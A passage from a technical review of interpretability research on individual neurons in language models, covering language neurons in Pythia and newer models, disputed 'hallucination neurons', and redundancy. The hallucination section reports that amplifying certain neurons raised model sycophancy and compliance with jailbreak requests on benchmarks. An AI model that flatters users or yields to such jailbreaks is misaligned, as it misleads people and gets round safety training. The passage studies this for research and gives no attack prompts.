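| 20 | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German by 0.4% |
| 30 | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.97 |
| 100 | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German by over 10% |

Probing the model at checkpoint 20 would have revealed an excellent German neuron, but ablating it would have shown that the model barely depended on it. The neuron's F1 score changed little after checkpoint 30, while its importance kept growing. A probe trained on a finished model can't show whether a neuron is at the early or late stage of such a process.

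The sudden appearance of German neurons near checkpoint 10 may have little to do with German in particular, because the model acquired most of its general abilities at about the same time. Quirke and colleagues suggest that this may partly be due to Pythia's training schedule, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start.

### How the model came to depend on it

Quirke and colleagues separated L3N669's direct effect on predictions from its indirect effect, which passes through later layers. They measured the indirect effect by leaving the neuron intact but replacing the later layers' outputs with those from a run in which the neuron was ablated. Both effects were large on ordinary German text.

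The direct effect arises because the neuron makes common German words more likely, whatever the sentence is about. Quirke and colleagues multiplied the neuron's output vector by the logit weights for 188 common tokens in each language. The neuron strongly raised the logits of the German tokens and hardly changed those of the English ones.

To study the indirect effect, they used 189 German trigrams, sequences of three tokens that often occur together. They placed each trigram after 20 random common German tokens so that the model couldn't use the meaning of the sentence to complete it. Ablating L3N669 damaged predictions on these trigrams mainly through the indirect effect. Neurons in later layers respond to the start of a German trigram and make its last token more likely, but only if L3N669 is active.

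The model learned most of these trigrams around checkpoint 10, at the same time as the German neuron. Before checkpoint 30, ablating the neuron had almost no effect on the loss on these trigrams. By the end of training, ablating it more than doubled that loss, although the intact model's predictions had barely improved in the meantime. The model could at first complete the trigrams without the German neuron, but it gradually lost that ability.

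So a large ablation effect doesn't show that the model would be worse if it had never developed the neuron. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the dependence developed because it reduces interference. A trigram detector that also requires a signal for German will respond less often to similar strings in other languages.

The trigrams exaggerate how much the model depends on the neuron, because Quirke and colleagues chose them for a large indirect effect. Choosing examples on which the finished model depends on the neuron also makes a rise during training more likely. But this selection doesn't affect the rise from 0.4 to over 10 percent on ordinary German text.

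L3N669 was also unusual. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons whose F1 for German reached 0.85 or more at some point in training. Most lost this ability between checkpoints 10 and 15, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss. The lack of effect is partly to be expected, since the researchers measured ablation effects only at every tenth checkpoint, and many of these neurons had stopped detecting German by the second measurement. Still, a high F1 clearly did not guarantee that a neuron was important. In this model, the probe's top choice was nevertheless the most important of the 229.

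### Groups of neurons in newer models

GPT-2 small, like Pythia, has single neurons that respond to the type of text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) used the model's weights to identify hundreds of them, including one that distinguishes British from American English. Like a probe, this method shows what a neuron responds to but not whether the model depends on it.

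Newer studies that do intervene on language neurons usually change hundreds or thousands at once. They provide good evidence that some groups matter, but they don't show whether any single neuron in a group matters.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, report the largest effects. They measured each neuron's average absolute activation on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For each of the four, they took the 2 percent of neurons most active on it relative to the others and set them to zero at every token. They left out the most active 0.1 percent of all neurons, since ablating these damages everything. The table shows how much more the loss rose than when they ablated the same number of random neurons, averaged over the four groups.

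| Model | Neurons in each group | Rise on the group's own text (nats) | Rise on the other texts (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5,017 | 1.82 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4,587 | 2.19 | −0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 9,175 | 3.37 | +0.01 |

Ablating the Chinese group in Mistral had the strongest effect. It raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats, which means the typical probability of the right token fell by a factor of more than 5,000. The loss on English rose by only 0.013 nats.

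Armstrong and colleagues conclude that language groups matter more in larger models. This is compatible with the Pythia result, although the two seem to conflict. If a larger model spreads its signal for Chinese over more neurons, each neuron matters less, but the group can matter as much or more. In Mistral, the top 2,293 Chinese neurons together raised the loss by 6.09 nats. Dividing this equally gives less than 0.003 nats per neuron, similar to the 0.004 nats in the rough calculation for the largest Pythia model. The division is only illustrative, because the neurons' joint effect needn't equal the sum of their separate effects.

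The evidence that size is the cause is also weak, since the three models come from different developers and had different training data. The paper is an unfinished draft and gives inconsistent figures (94 and 72 percent) for the share of the maximum damage that comes from the top 2 percent of neurons. It also uses only one random set for comparison, which should matter little for an effect of several nats but makes the smaller effects uncertain.

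### How specific the groups are

Armstrong and colleagues ran the same test on four broad subject areas, including biomedicine and the humanities. A probe on the model's activations classified the subject with over 85 percent accuracy, but no neuron was strongly selective for one subject. Ablating a subject's top neurons did at most 2.4 times as much damage to that subject as to the others, compared with at least 37 times for languages. They describe the damage across subjects as flat, which slightly overstates the result, since in every model the subject whose neurons were ablated was damaged most on average.

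They attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese and English consist of largely different tokens, so training on one mostly changes parameters that the other doesn't need. Biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary and grammar. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the training data.

Even the language groups were less specific than they appear in the table. Ablating the code neurons lowered accuracy on 150 school maths problems, written in English, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than ablating random neurons did. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as mathematical reasoning carried by code neurons. A simpler possibility is that the group includes neurons for digits and symbols, because these are more common in code than in the three kinds of text it was compared with.

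Programming languages overlap even more with each other. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) identifies groups of neurons for five programming languages, each with less than 0.7 percent of a model's neurons. Ablating the C++ group lowered performance on Java by 35.8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 23.6 percent in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In the Llama model, ablating the Python group lowered performance on JavaScript by 77.6 percent, but ablating the JavaScript group improved performance on Python. In the Qwen model, ablating the Python group had a negligible effect on JavaScript.

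Ablating random neurons also greatly reduced performance in this study. In the Qwen model, ablating 27,086 neurons that matter for all five languages reduced performance to zero, but ablating the same number of random neurons reduced it by 49 to 69 percent. Without this comparison, a large drop from ablating a language's own group would be weak evidence that those neurons matter specifically for that language. (The paper counts about 4.6 million neurons in the model, so it must include units outside the definition used here.) The overlap is also consistent with *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which found language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 for most programming languages but not for Java or C#, whose representations closely resemble those of other languages.

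*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compares neurons associated with a human language in both normal and shuffled text to neurons associated with it only in normal text. Ablating the first kind did the most damage and, in Hindi, made the model produce badly formed words. Ablating the second kind had weaker effects and slightly improved predictions in English and French. The important neurons in these Llama models therefore seem to have more to do with script and spelling than with grammar.

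Text in a language often reflects a particular culture too, so a probe trained on French text may pick up both. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), ablating neurons for a culture mainly damaged predictions on text about that culture, while ablating random neurons had a negligible effect. Neurons specific to the culture but not to its language accounted for about 76 percent of the damage, which suggests that the language and culture signals are partly separate.

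### How the choice of neurons and values affects the result

A group that is clearly associated with a language may still have no effect. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, compared two ways of choosing neurons in LLaMA2-7B. The first, called LAPE, selects neurons by how often they are active in each language. The second estimates how much each neuron contributes to the model's output by tracing the output score back through the layers, and selects neurons whose contributions are unusually concentrated in one language. (Le and Li count each column of an MLP layer's weight matrices as a neuron, which isn't quite the definition used here.)

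They set each group to zero and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in the group's language. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 25.

| Language | Intact | Chosen by activity (LAPE) | Chosen at random | Chosen by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.8 | 45.8 | 42.5 | 34.8 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 34.1 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| Vietnamese | 37.2 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 22.3 |

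Neurons chosen by activity mattered less than random ones in all three languages. Neurons chosen by contribution mattered much more in English and Vietnamese, but not in Chinese. But they were not very specific to one language. Ablating the Vietnamese group lowered accuracy in English by 11 points, and ablating the English group lowered it in Vietnamese by 9. The best evidence for specificity comes from the chat version of the same model, where ablating the Vietnamese group found in the original model lowered accuracy by 12 points in Vietnamese and only 3 in English.

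LAPE's failure seems to conflict with the results of Armstrong and colleagues, who also selected neurons by their activations and found very large effects. The studies differ in their models, exact selection rules and group sizes. The outcome measure may matter just as much. To predict Chinese text, a model has to produce Chinese tokens, but to answer a multiple-choice question it only has to read Chinese and pick a letter. Neurons that help a model write a language may have little effect on such a test.

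Armstrong and colleagues found that the Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers, which supports this explanation. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) also supports it. That paper studied neurons thought to move the model's internal representation towards the language of its answer. Deactivating the top 1,000 in LLaMA3-8B often made the model produce gibberish, but sometimes it gave a coherent answer to the question in a different language. General damage could cause the gibberish, but a coherent answer in the wrong language is hard to explain unless the model had understood the question and lost part of the signal for which language to write in.

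The replacement value can also decide the outcome. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) deactivated the neurons for several widely used languages, one after another. Setting them to zero didn't produce the intended effects, which required values of −1 in Llama-3.1-8B and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. If these neurons are normally near zero on other languages, setting them to −2.5 removes the signal for a language and also pushes the model away from it. In that case, the experiment shows that the neurons can influence which language the model uses, but the failure at zero suggests that the model can use the language without them.

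## Hallucination neurons: three studies that disagree

A language model hallucinates when it gives a plausible but false answer. If a few neurons caused this, researchers could reduce hallucination by turning them down. Three studies used similar sparse probes to look for such neurons, and all found small sets that predict false answers. They disagree about the effect of changing the neurons' activations. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, concluded that the neurons control how readily a model goes along with a user. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found no significant effect on false answers. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* reports a small effect in an unexpected direction.

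### Scoring a neuron's contribution

A high activation changes the residual stream very little if the neuron's output vector is short. Gao and colleagues therefore didn't train their probe on activations. They used a score called CETT, which divides the length of the vector that a neuron adds to the stream by the length of the vector that its whole layer adds:

scoreᵢ = |aᵢ| × ‖wᵢ‖ / ‖a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ‖

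For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 1. If the layer's total has length 20, the neuron's score is 0.05.

Gao and colleagues call this "a measure of causal efficacy", but it only measures the size of the neuron's output vector and ignores its direction, so it can't show whether later layers respond to that output. Output vectors that point in opposite directions partly cancel, so the scores in a layer can add up to much more than 1.

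To collect examples, they asked each model questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, leaving out those it declined to answer. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that contained the answer itself, and the researchers averaged each neuron's score over these tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response. Only the answer tokens of false answers counted as positive examples. This discourages the probe from choosing neurons that respond to any factual claim. (One formula in the paper gives true and false answers the opposite labels, presumably by mistake.)

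The probe was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which chooses the weights θ that minimise

−log-likelihood of the labels + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … )

The penalty adds λ to the loss for every unit of weight, so a neuron gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. When λ is large, almost all the weights are exactly zero. Gao and colleagues kept the neurons with positive weights, which contribute more when the answer is false, and called them H-neurons.

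They tried several values of λ and chose the one with the highest sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This makes sense for a practical tool, because it avoids neurons that the model needs for other purposes. But it means they partly selected the neurons for being harmless to suppress.

### Detection in six models

The next table gives the probes' accuracy in percent. The first number in each cell is for a probe trained on the H-neurons, and the second is for a probe trained on the same number of random neurons. NQ contains general questions, BioASQ contains biomedical ones, and the last column covers questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine.

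| Model | Neurons kept (%) | TriviaQA | NQ | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.035 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
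| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

These percentages are about 160 neurons in Mistral-7B and about nine in Llama-3.1-8B. On the three sets of real questions, the H-neurons beat random neurons by 7 to 20 points, even though the probes were trained only on TriviaQA. This is good evidence that hallucination can be decoded from the H-neurons. But nine random neurons out of more than 450,000 are a weak comparison, since most will be nearly inactive. The results on questions about invented things are less consistent, and in Llama-3.1-8B the H-neurons did worse than random ones.

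### Scaling the neurons

Gao and colleagues suspected that the H-neurons encode a general tendency to comply, even at the expense of truth or safety. A model with this tendency would rather invent an answer than admit that it doesn't know. To test the idea, they multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the model complied on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model receives | What counts as compliance |
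|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | A question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers | Answering without correcting the premise |
| FaithEval | A passage containing invented facts | Giving the answer that the passage supports |
| Sycophancy | A challenge to an answer it got right ("Are you sure?") | Switching to a wrong answer |
| Jailbreak | A forbidden request, worded to get past safety training | Giving harmful information |

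Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four. The average slope was about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones, presumably in percentage points per unit of the scaling factor. If so, going from 0 to 3 would raise compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that larger models are more robust, but a difference of this size between two groups of three models could easily be due to chance.

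Compliance didn't always rise steadily with the scaling factor. On FalseQA and Jailbreak, it fluctuated or dropped in some models at intermediate factors. On Sycophancy, it rose at first in Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, and then fell. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong scaling pushes the model into states that never occurred in training.

They used random neurons as a control for detection but report no such control for scaling, so general damage could explain some of the results. For example, a damaged model might miss a false premise, or abandon a right answer because it can no longer work that answer out. But a scaling factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged, so general damage should increase as the factor moves away from 1 in either direction. Compliance instead tended to fall when the factor was below 1 and rise when it was above 1. General damage also can't easily explain why amplifying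 the neurons would make the model pick the answer supported by an invented passage more often.

The missing control matters more for the size of the effect than for its direction. Zhao and colleagues found that most randomly chosen neurons push a given answer slightly up or down, so a random set would probably have some effect on compliance too. Random sets would be unlikely to push compliance upwards in six models and on four benchmarks. But Gao and colleagues didn't scale random neurons with similar contributions, so they can't show that 3 points per unit is unusually large for neurons that are active while a model answers.

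None of the four benchmarks measures how often a model gives false answers to ordinary questions. The experiment is evidence that H-neurons influence compliance, but it doesn't show that turning them down reduces hallucination in the usual sense.

### No effect on wrong answers

Vaddi and Vaddi measured wrong answers directly. They first trained probes in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on six kinds of task: trivia questions, legal holdings, the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgements and finding security flaws in code. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged sentiment. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the length of its output vector. Unlike CETT, this score keeps the activation's sign and isn't divided by the layer's total.

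Vaddi and Vaddi measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Probes averaged 0.783 on the task they were trained on, but only 0.563 on the other five. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that models have different hallucination neurons for different fields of knowledge.

The format of the tasks may also explain this, though they didn't test it. Five of the six tasks have a few fixed answers. If a model makes most of its mistakes on code when it answers "yes", any neuron that makes it answer "yes" will predict those mistakes, and a probe that relies on that neuron will be useless or misleading on another task. This could also explain why some probes did far worse than guessing, such as one trained on code that had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgements. *Hallucination Neurons and Where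 to Find Them* used only open-ended factual questions, and its probes transferred between datasets with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.87.

Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the top neurons for each task by factors of 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 3 in Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 200 new questions per task and applied the same factors to random neurons.

| Scaling factor | Change in rate of wrong answers, same task | Change on other tasks | p |
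|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.0019 | +0.0001 | 0.316 |
| 3 | −0.0006 | −0.0042 | 0.535 |

No factor had a significant effect, and scaling random neurons changed the rate by about 0.000. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons are diagnostic markers of hallucination but are too few to control it.

The p-value for zeroing is 0.316, which puts the change roughly one standard error from zero and gives a 95 percent interval of about −0.2 to +0.6 percentage points. The paper doesn't state whether the test compared questions or whole tasks, but this makes little difference to the interval. Zeroing the neurons is therefore unlikely to have reduced wrong answers by even half a point on average. However, most of these tasks require a choice from a fixed list, so a neuron could make the model noticeably less confident without changing any answers.

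### Why L1 selection is unstable

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* repeats Gao and colleagues' method on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Its detection results are roughly as good. The paper describes them as better, but it compares AUROC with plain accuracy. It also attributes the earlier figures to a different model family, although they match Gao and colleagues' figures for Gemma 3 4B. The fairest comparison is between probes trained on TriviaQA. Averaged over true and false answers, the new probes' accuracy was 71 percent on TriviaQA (77 in the original study), 78 on BioASQ (originally 71) and 65 on NQ (originally 71).

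The paper's main contribution is five checks for any claim that a sparse probe has located a behaviour in particular neurons. In this table, overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Check | Method | Warning sign | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Find each selected neuron's highest correlation with an unselected one | Over about 30% of neurons above 0.7 | 19 of 22 neurons |
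| Stability | Repeat the selection on at least five random resamples of the data | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Ranking | Refit the probe with an L2 penalty and compare the top neurons | Under 50% of neurons in common | 0 to 25% |
| Intervention | Scale the selected neurons, and random ones from the same layers | No threshold | Described below |
| Transfer | Repeat the selection on other datasets and models | Average overlap near zero | 0 to 0.29 between datasets |

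The 22 neurons come from three separate selections, one for each dataset.

The low stability follows from how the L1 penalty treats correlated neurons. Suppose two neurons have almost identical scores, and the best fit needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. The L1 penalty is λ whether one neuron has all the weight or each has 0.5. The neuron that fits the sample slightly better therefore tends to get all the weight, and changing a few examples can switch the weight to the other neuron. An L2 penalty adds up squared weights, so it is smallest when the two neurons share the weight equally (0.25 + 0.25 is less than 1).

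This also explains why the L1 and L2 rankings disagree. If 50 similar neurons share the weight under L2, each gets so little that none may reach the top of the ranking. The third check therefore mostly reflects the correlations seen in the first. Vaddi and Vaddi saw similar instability when they retrained each probe with different random seeds. The average overlap was 0.467, which for two sets of 100 neurons means about 64 in common.

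The paper acknowledges that the thresholds are rules of thumb. It also doesn't report how many randomly chosen neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with some other neuron, so the selected neurons may be typical in this respect. But the result still shows that other neurons could replace most of the selected ones in a probe. That makes it risky to give a particular neuron a special role only because one probe selected it, though it doesn't make the probe any worse at detecting hallucination.

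A few neurons did recur. For example, neuron 4146 in layer 16 appeared in Gemma's sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ, and in MedGemma's set for BioASQ. The paper proposes ablating it alone as a next step.

### What suppression did to accuracy

The paper's intervention check multiplied the selected neurons' activations by 0 or 2 and measured the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. Each condition had 500 questions and five random seeds.

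| Model and dataset | Neurons | Suppressed | Unchanged | Doubled | "Random baseline" | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 9 | 47.2 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 48.2 | below 0.001 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 7 | 47.7 | 48.6 | 46.7 | 50.4 | 0.026 |

The lower accuracy under suppression is much weaker evidence than the paper suggests. The paper interprets it as confirmation that the neurons have a larger causal effect than random ones.

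The paper never defines the "random baseline" column, but it most naturally means accuracy after suppressing random neurons from the same layers, because the fourth check requires that test. On that reading, suppressing random neurons lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 1.4 points and suppressing the selected ones lowered it by 2.4, a difference of one point, or five questions out of 500. On BioASQ, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as large a change as the selected neurons caused. If random neurons can change accuracy this much in either direction, a fall of 2.4 points is not remarkable.

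The p-values don't settle the matter either, because they come from McNemar's test of suppression against no change, which random neurons might also pass.

The paper also doesn't explain how the test uses the five seeds. A fall of 2.4 points on 500 questions is a net loss of 12 right answers. For that to give a p-value below 0.001, 12 answers would have to turn wrong and none turn right. On BioASQ, the net loss is four or five answers, which could barely produce a p-value near 0.026 even if no answer improved. The test therefore probably pooled all five seeds, giving 2,500 answers.

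On TriviaQA, the runs with different seeds probably used mostly the same questions, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Accuracy varied by only 0.3 to 0.4 points across seeds, whereas it would typically vary by about 2.2 points across fresh samples of 500 questions.

The direction of the effect is also puzzling. If these neurons cause hallucination, suppressing them should presumably make the model more accurate, not less. There are at least three possible explanations, none of which the paper tests:

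- Suppression may cause general damage. Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy in both models, as any disturbance might. The paper acknowledges that it can't rule this out because it didn't test the models' other abilities.
- The model may guess less often. The paper counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so replacing a false answer with "I don't know" wouldn't change the score, while giving up a lucky guess would lower it. Accuracy could then fall even as hallucination decreased. But doubling the activations should encourage guessing and so raise accuracy, which it didn't.
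- The set may include neurons that support right answers. Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, whereas this paper kept every neuron with a weight other than zero. A negative weight means that the neuron contributes more when the answer is true.

Counting right answers, false answers and refusals separately would test the second explanation. Suppressing only the neurons with positive weights would test the third.

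### Medical answers and invented citations

Two further studies tested hallucination neurons on more specialised material. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of medical questions. Probes trained on a single layer's activations from just before the model began its answer reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. Using CETT instead of activations made almost no difference. Selected neurons beat random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50. With 500 neurons, a random set did nearly as well as the best probe.

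Some of this success may have little to do with hallucination. The error rate differed greatly between datasets: the medical model Meditron-7B was wrong on 74 percent of one set of exam questions but only 5 percent of one set of research questions. The paper's counts imply that a probe that used only the dataset a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77 for Meditron and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA, close to the actual 0.80 and 0.77. Within the two sets of exam questions, probes for these models reached only 0.58 to 0.61. The evidence is stronger for Llama-3.1-8B, whose probes had AUROCs of at least 0.78 within every dataset.

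Vankadaru and colleagues then changed the neurons with the highest CETT scores, which moved the models' output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95 percent interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger interventions didn't make right answers more or less likely. They also used McNemar's test to compare the targeted intervention with controls, and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

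Some of these tests had little chance of finding an effect because they included fewer than 50 wrong answers. The combined estimate is more informative, and its upper limit is about one point. But the experiments changed only one layer at a time, whereas Gao and colleagues changed neurons throughout the model.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) report a more positive result in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They studied the academic references that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct produces from memory, which often contain invented details. They looked for separate neurons for errors in authors, titles, venues, years and DOIs (permanent identifiers for papers). To make the selection more stable, they combined the L1 and L2 penalties, which makes correlated neurons more likely to be selected together, and kept the neurons selected consistently.

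Amplifying these neurons increased errors, and suppressing them made the references more accurate, while ablating random neurons brought no such improvement. The earlier studies lacked this combination of factual errors, an effect in the expected direction and a random control. However, the evidence comes from one model and an unusual task. Probes trained on one part of a reference did little better than chance on the others, so these neurons are unlikely to control hallucination in general.

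### Explaining the disagreement

On ordinary factual questions, the studies' numbers disagree less than their conclusions. Suppressing nine neurons in Gemma lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 2.4 points. If Vaddi and Vaddi had found the same drop on trivia and no effect on their other five tasks, their average would have been 0.4 points, which is within their 95 percent interval. However, they state that all their effects were below one point. If this applies to each task separately, it rules out a 2.4-point drop on trivia, but not the one-point drop that remains after subtracting the effect of suppressing random neurons.

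The larger disagreement is with Gao and colleagues, who found effects of several points. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the neurons may affect compliance but not factual accuracy. This is plausible, because a model can stop flattering users without learning any new facts. It would also fit how Gao and colleagues chose λ, which favoured neurons that could be suppressed without lowering TriviaQA accuracy. But it remains a conjecture, because Gao and colleagues didn't report the accuracy they measured with the neurons suppressed, and the other studies didn't measure compliance.

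*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* attributes its smaller effect partly to stricter labelling, because it used a question only if all ten responses were right or all ten were wrong. This is unconvincing, since Gao and colleagues applied the same rule. The treatment of refusals is a more important difference. Gao and colleagues excluded questions that the model declined to answer, while the later paper counted refusals as wrong, so its probe may partly detect that the model is about to refuse. Suppressing refusal neurons would have quite different effects from suppressing compliance neurons, but no study has tested this either.

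The number of neurons may also matter. In Gemma-3-4B, Gao and colleagues scaled about 35 neurons, and the later paper scaled nine. But the original set for Llama-3.1-8B also had only about nine, so a small set doesn't necessarily have a small effect. Testing whether the number matters would require scaling sets of different sizes in the same model. Vankadaru and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention rather than the number of neurons.

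The published numbers allow a partial test of only one explanation, low statistical power. Low power may explain some of the individual comparisons on medical questions, but it doesn't explain the average result of Vaddi and Vaddi, whose interval is too narrow to include an effect of several points.

One experiment could test most of these explanations. A researcher would select neurons in Gemma-3-4B by the original method, scale them and several hundred random sets of neurons with similar contributions, and record compliance, right answers, false answers and refusals in the same runs. If scaling the selected neurons changed compliance more than scaling almost any of the random sets did, but didn't do the same for the rate of false answers, both Gao and colleagues and Vaddi and Vaddi would be right about what they measured.

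## Redundancy: when several neurons carry the same information

Vaddi and Vaddi scaled neurons that predict wrong answers, and the rate of wrong answers stayed the same. A similar result from ablating a single neuron doesn't rule out that the model uses that neuron, because other neurons may carry the same signal. A sparse probe tends to leave those other neurons out.

### Either neuron, both neurons or the sum

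In this invented example, neurons A and B each output 1 on French text and 0 on English text. A unit in the next layer adds the two outputs and fires if the sum is at least 1. The sum is 2 on French text. Ablating either neuron lowers it to 1, so the unit still fires. Ablating both lowers it to 0, and the unit stops firing. No part of the model adjusts to the loss of A, since B outputs 1 whether or not A is ablated.

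If the threshold is 2 instead, the unit needs both neurons. A third version has no threshold, and the unit outputs half the sum. The table gives the unit's output in each case.

| Test | Either is enough (threshold 1) | Both needed (threshold 2) | Additive (half the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text, intact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| French text, A ablated | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| French text, both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
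| French text, only A left in | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| English text, A clamped at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| English text, A clamped at 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating A alone makes it look useless if either neuron is enough, and indispensable if both are needed. Ablating every neuron in the group except A gives the opposite impression. With two neurons, that means ablating only B, but with ten duplicates it means ablating nine neurons rather than one. Ablating the whole group gives the same result in all three cases, so it can't show how the neurons combine. Clamping A at its normal value distinguishes the cases, but clamping it at twice that value makes A look sufficient in all of them.

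Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the three cases OR, AND and ADDER gates. They looked for these gates in GPT-2 small, among the connections between attention heads and MLP layers rather than among neurons. One search started from a normal run and disrupted connections, and the other started from a disrupted run and restored them. They labelled a connection AND if only the first search found it, OR if only the second did, and ADDER if both did.

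They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, but this follows largely from the labelling, because the first search had already passed over those connections. The sources of the connections are better evidence of real redundancy. OR connections into the same component came almost exclusively from components with the same known function, whereas AND connections typically came from components with different functions.

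Activation times gradient, a common shortcut for ranking neurons, misses duplicates just as single ablation does. In the first column of the table, the sum is well above the threshold, so a small change to A has no effect and the gradient is zero.

### What a sparse probe leaves out

A one-neuron probe for French would do equally well with A or B, so the choice between them is arbitrary. A two-neuron probe may still leave out B, because B adds nothing once the probe has A. A much weaker neuron that corrects a few of A's mistakes would improve the score more. The researcher then ablates only A and finds no effect. The same problem appears with the hallucination neurons, where the selections were unstable and most of the selected neurons were closely correlated with a neuron that was not selected.

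Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a search for the sparsest probe may miss important neurons that are redundant within the probing dataset. In their method, these neurons should make the initial shortlist, because that step scores each neuron separately. The search for the best small combination then drops them. A researcher can therefore find many candidate duplicates in the shortlist.

Two neurons that give a probe the same information may still affect the model differently. If their activations are identical but their output vectors are at right angles, they may affect different neurons in later layers, and one can't replace the other. Correlated activations are a reason to ablate neurons together, but they don't show that the neurons are interchangeable.

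### Finding the other neurons

Gurnee and colleagues recommend iterative pruning. The researcher trains a sparse probe, removes the selected neurons from the candidates, and trains a new probe on the rest, repeating until the probes perform poorly. The researcher then ablates all the selected neurons together. The search takes little compute because the researcher records the activations only once and retrains only a small classifier each round.

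It is harder to know when to stop, because many neurons correlate weakly with French. The F1 score may fall slowly while the list fills with neurons that have little to do with the language. Amnesic probing, which uses a similar loop, had to remove almost all of BERT's directions to erase syntactic dependency. It is safer to ablate the accumulated set after every round and compare the effect with that of ablating random neurons matched for number, layer and size of disturbance.

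Another option is to ablate a neuron together with those whose activations correlate strongly with its own. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, comparing one neuron with all the others takes about 524,000 correlations, which are easy to compute. Sorting all the model's neurons into clusters by comparing every pair takes about 137 billion. The researcher also has to choose a correlation threshold, and a low one produces large groups whose removal would damage almost any behaviour.

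A cumulative ablation curve shows how the damage grows as the researcher ablates the top neuron in a ranking, then the top two, and so on. Each point takes one run over the test data. A steady fall suggests that the neurons contribute separately, while a flat stretch followed by a steep drop suggests redundancy. The shape of the curve depends heavily on the ranking. If neurons A and B carry the same information but a sparse probe ranks A first and B thousandth, the curve may stay flat for 999 neurons. Iterative pruning gives a better order because it should select B soon after removing A.

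Testing every combination would avoid these problems, but there are too many. A layer with 11,000 neurons has about 60 million pairs and 220 billion sets of three. At 100 tests per second, the pairs would take a week and the sets of three about 70 years. Sajjad and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it quickly in every case. They list several shortcuts, including beam search, which keeps the most promising sets at each size and extends them. Beam search can fail on exact duplicates, because neither A nor B has any effect alone, so neither looks promising at the first step.

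### Averaging over many subsets

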